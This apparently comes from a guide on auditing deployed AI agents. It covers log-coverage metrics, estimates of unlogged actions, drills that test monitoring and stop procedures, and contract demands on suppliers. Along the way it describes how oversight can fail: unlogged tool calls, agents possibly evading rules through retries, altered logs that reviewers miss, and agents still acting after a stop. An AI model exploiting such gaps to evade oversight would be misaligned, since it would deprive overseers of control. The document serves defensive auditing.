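Nian and colleagues' *Auditable Agents* turns auditability into five questions, each with a metric. Suppose an agent took 50 actions that matter in one run. The log contains 46 of them, 40 of those entries have all the required fields, and 30 actions have a full chain of responsibility. The log shows six of the run's eight phases and has enough information to check whether the agent followed four of the company's five rules. It has a hash chain but no signatures.

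| Question | Main metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log | 46 ÷ 50 = 92% |
| What happened, in detail? | Share of logged actions with all required fields | 40 ÷ 46 = 87% |
| In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the log shows | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Did it comply? | Share of rules that the log can settle | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a full chain | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
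| Can the evidence be trusted? | Integrity level, from 0 to 3 | 2 |

The four unlogged actions could include the email that leaked the customer list. They are also unlikely to be a random sample. If all four came from one tool that bypasses the recorder, the log covers 0% of that tool's actions, so the company should calculate coverage for each tool separately.

The six incomplete entries show that something happened but leave out a detail, such as who received a message. The table's second metric is stricter than the one Nian and colleagues define, which gives partial credit for incomplete entries. If each of the six entries lacked one field out of ten, their metric would be (40 + 6 × 0.9) ÷ 46, or about 99%, even if the missing field was always the recipient.

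If the two missing phases were a blocked attempt and a retry, nobody could tell whether the agent got round a rule. The rule that can't be checked from the log might be the one about approving outside emails, and the agent could have broken it every time.

Four of the 20 actions without a full chain are missing from the log. The other 16 are in the log but aren't linked to the person who started the work, so an investigator may blame the last agent in the chain. Without signatures or an outside copy of the latest code, someone who controls the log could have rewritten all of it (see "Keeping the record complete and unaltered").

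Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every metric reaches a threshold that the company sets, but they give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. A company can reasonably require 100% coverage for payments and outside emails, because the bank or the mail server keeps its own list to check against. It can accept less for calendar look-ups.

The figure of 50 actions has to come from a source other than the log. In a test run, the tester can count the actions. For ordinary runs, the count has to come from another system, and sometimes no system has a full list. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can then give an estimate. Suppose the affected systems' records show 40 actions, the agent's log shows 46, and 37 appear in both. The log then contains 37 ÷ 40, or 92.5%, of the actions in those records. If it contains the same share of all actions, the total is 46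 ÷ 0.925, or about 50. The two sources together contain 49 different actions, so one action is probably missing from both.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, though Theodoro excluded another 23 with faulty data. Without a record of the final state of the affected systems, the interval contained the true number in only 10 runs. The method can also fail without warning. In simulations where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The method is a useful cross-check, but a poor basis for assuring a regulator that the logs are complete.

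### Four drills

Drills test the whole monitoring system, including the people who answer its alarms. They should use invented data and addresses that the company controls. Where it is safe, they should run on the live system, because a test system may log differently. The staff who answer alarms should not know about the drill, but one senior person should know and be able to call it off. The company should write down what counts as failure before the drill, or almost any result will look acceptable.

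A tester can plant a marked record, such as an invented customer with a unique name, in the database and give an agent a task that would send it to an outside test mailbox. Later trials can have the agent reword the record, or save it in a shared folder for another agent to send the next day. The monitoring fails if the record arrives without being held or setting off an alarm. It partly fails if an alarm goes off but the log doesn't show the record's route. ASIS International's *How to Set Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* recommends suspending an agent's privileges when it tries to process any marked data. That is too strict for a busy customer database, where a routine report may read every row. An alarm when the record moves somewhere new is more practical.

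**One test is to stage a forbidden action.** An employee who has agreed to help asks an agent to change the bank details of an invented supplier, which the rules forbid. The tester notes when the agent acts, when the alarm goes off, when a person responds and when the agent stops. If the action can't be undone, an alarm after it takes effect is a failure. For overpaid refunds, a 20-minute delay might be acceptable. At least one trial should take place on a Saturday night. The tester should also note which system raised the alarm, since at AISI it was general network monitoring, not a system built to watch the agent. If the model refuses the request, the trial hasn't tested the monitoring and doesn't count as a success.

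**One test is to reconstruct a past run.** Someone picks a run at random and gives its records to a colleague who wasn't involved. The colleague answers the five questions, citing an entry for each answer and noting which system wrote it. The drill fails if a question has no answer, or if the colleague's account conflicts with the mail server or database. The run should be a few weeks old, so that the drill also tests whether records last, because some disappear quickly. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, writes some of its logs to a folder for temporary files. Repeating the task can't replace the drill, because the agent may act differently the second time.

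A convincing account of what the agent did is not enough to pass the test, because the records behind it may have been altered. Dai and colleagues gave the records of coding runs to three language models, which correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But the model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones flagged only 49% of the altered records, along with 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, judged by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. Comparing each record with a second log, written outside the agent software, worked far better. In one set of runs, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. To test for this weakness, a tester can remove one entry from a copy of the records before giving it to the colleague, then see whether the colleague's checks reveal the gap.

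To test whether the normal stop procedure works, the tester starts an agent that has an email waiting in a queue and a subtask running with a second agent, then uses the procedure to stop the first agent. Next, the tester tries that agent's old keys and watches the queue until the email's sending time has passed. The drill fails if a key still works, the email goes out or the second agent keeps working.

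### What a few successful drills can show

Passing a drill 20 times in a row does not show that the monitoring always works. If it misses a share p of such events, and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
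|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one miss in 20 trials, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 22%. Few companies can stage 299 forbidden actions, but a program can move a marked record every night. The trials need to be varied and recent. A year of nightly tests may cover several versions of the model and the monitor, so a fault in the newest version could go unnoticed among months of good results.

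Even a long series of tests covers only the kinds of event that the tester thought of, and a real attacker may choose another. Failures are easier to interpret than passes, because a single failure justifies a fix without any statistics. If the queued email goes out even once, the stop procedure has a fault.

### How ready current tools are

Nian and colleagues checked the code of six open-source agent projects with a scanner that some of them had developed. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 (44%) as critical. Most findings (64%) concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

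The scan is only indirect evidence about auditability because it looked for security flaws, not missing log entries. A project can have many flaws and a good log, or the reverse. Nian and colleagues argue that a system needs basic security before anyone can trust its records, which is reasonable but doesn't show how many records are missing. Some of the findings may also be false alarms. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, the tool reported 680 findings, then classified 615 of them as probably false. Several of the six projects are also research software that few offices would use.

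Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the same software writes it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. A company can add a separate recorder, such as a gateway, but should not expect a framework to include one.

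Commercial suppliers publish little that would help a buyer judge whether the monitoring works. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no information for 135 of 240 entries on safety (56%). For business workflow agents, the share was 66%.

| What the index found | Agents, out of 30 |
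|---|---|
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

For many of the business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. On some of these platforms, customers can stop one agent only by stopping all of them or withdrawing the deployment. The fourth drill would quickly reveal this limitation.

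Missing public information doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Suppliers may give customers documents they don't publish, and only four offered the researchers substantive corrections. The products have also changed since 2025. The index is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask suppliers than for predicting their answers.

### What to require of a supplier

The buyer should be able to export complete logs, with an explanation of every field, to its own system. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, part of the documentation for its agent platform, warns that the software has no audit database, no way to search audit records and no retention controls. A customer who doesn't send the records elsewhere may have nothing to search after an incident. Suppliers' own formats also make it harder to audit across systems, though the OpenTelemetry conventions help. Sharif goes too far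 in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposal for a common format, by saying that these formats make such audits impossible. Before signing, a buyer should ask for the export of a sample run and try the reconstruction drill on it.

**Logging failures.** The supplier should promise to report any logging gap it discovers, with the dates and kinds of event affected, even if it has already fixed the fault. Microsoft's handling of the Copilot gap shows why this belongs in the contract. The buyer should also ask what the agent does when it can't write to the log. In the system that Shaw tested, a company can have the software refuse the call, or let it run and leave a marker showing the gap. By default, the software lets the call run. Refusing is safer for payments and outside emails, but it means that work stops when logging fails.

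Waiting for each entry to reach the disk also limits speed. On a laptop, Shaw's system sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, and 19.4 in the worst of five tests. If the example company's 400,000 daily events all fell within eight hours and each needed a decision, it would need about 14 decisions a second on average. At the slowest speed tested, that would leave little room for busy periods.

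**Retention.** The supplier should state how long it keeps each kind of record and what happens to the records when the contract ends. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, flags any stated period shorter than the Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. It also flags logs that contain only samples or don't identify the system's version. The buyer can test whether the supplier keeps records for the stated period by requesting those of a run that is almost that old.

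Nian and colleagues propose that anyone who offers an agent system should fill in an **Auditability Card**, which has six questions about the system, one for each of the five dimensions and one about missing logs. They filled in part of a card for Aegis, their tool for checking tool calls. The last column lists questions a buyer could ask next.

| Subject | Answer for Aegis | Follow-up question |
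|---|---|---|
| Actions recorded | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision | Which actions can bypass the recorder? |
| Phases covered | Allowed, blocked, held and approved calls, but not delegation | Does a retry have its own entry? |
| Rules it can check | Rules about structure that the customer sets | Which of our rules can the log not settle? |
| Responsibility | The agent that acted and its session, with only part of the earlier chain | Can we trace each action to an employee? |
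| Protection of the record | Signatures and a hash chain | Who else holds a copy of the latest code? |
| Missing logs | No built-in recovery | Which other records would we have, and for how long? |

The Aegis card is useful because it discloses two weaknesses, in delegation and in missing logs. But a supplier fills in its own card, so each answer still needs testing. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record, whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it, and which record the agent does not write. A supplier's terms may restrict security tests, so the contract should also allow the buyer to run the four drills and repeat them after every major update.
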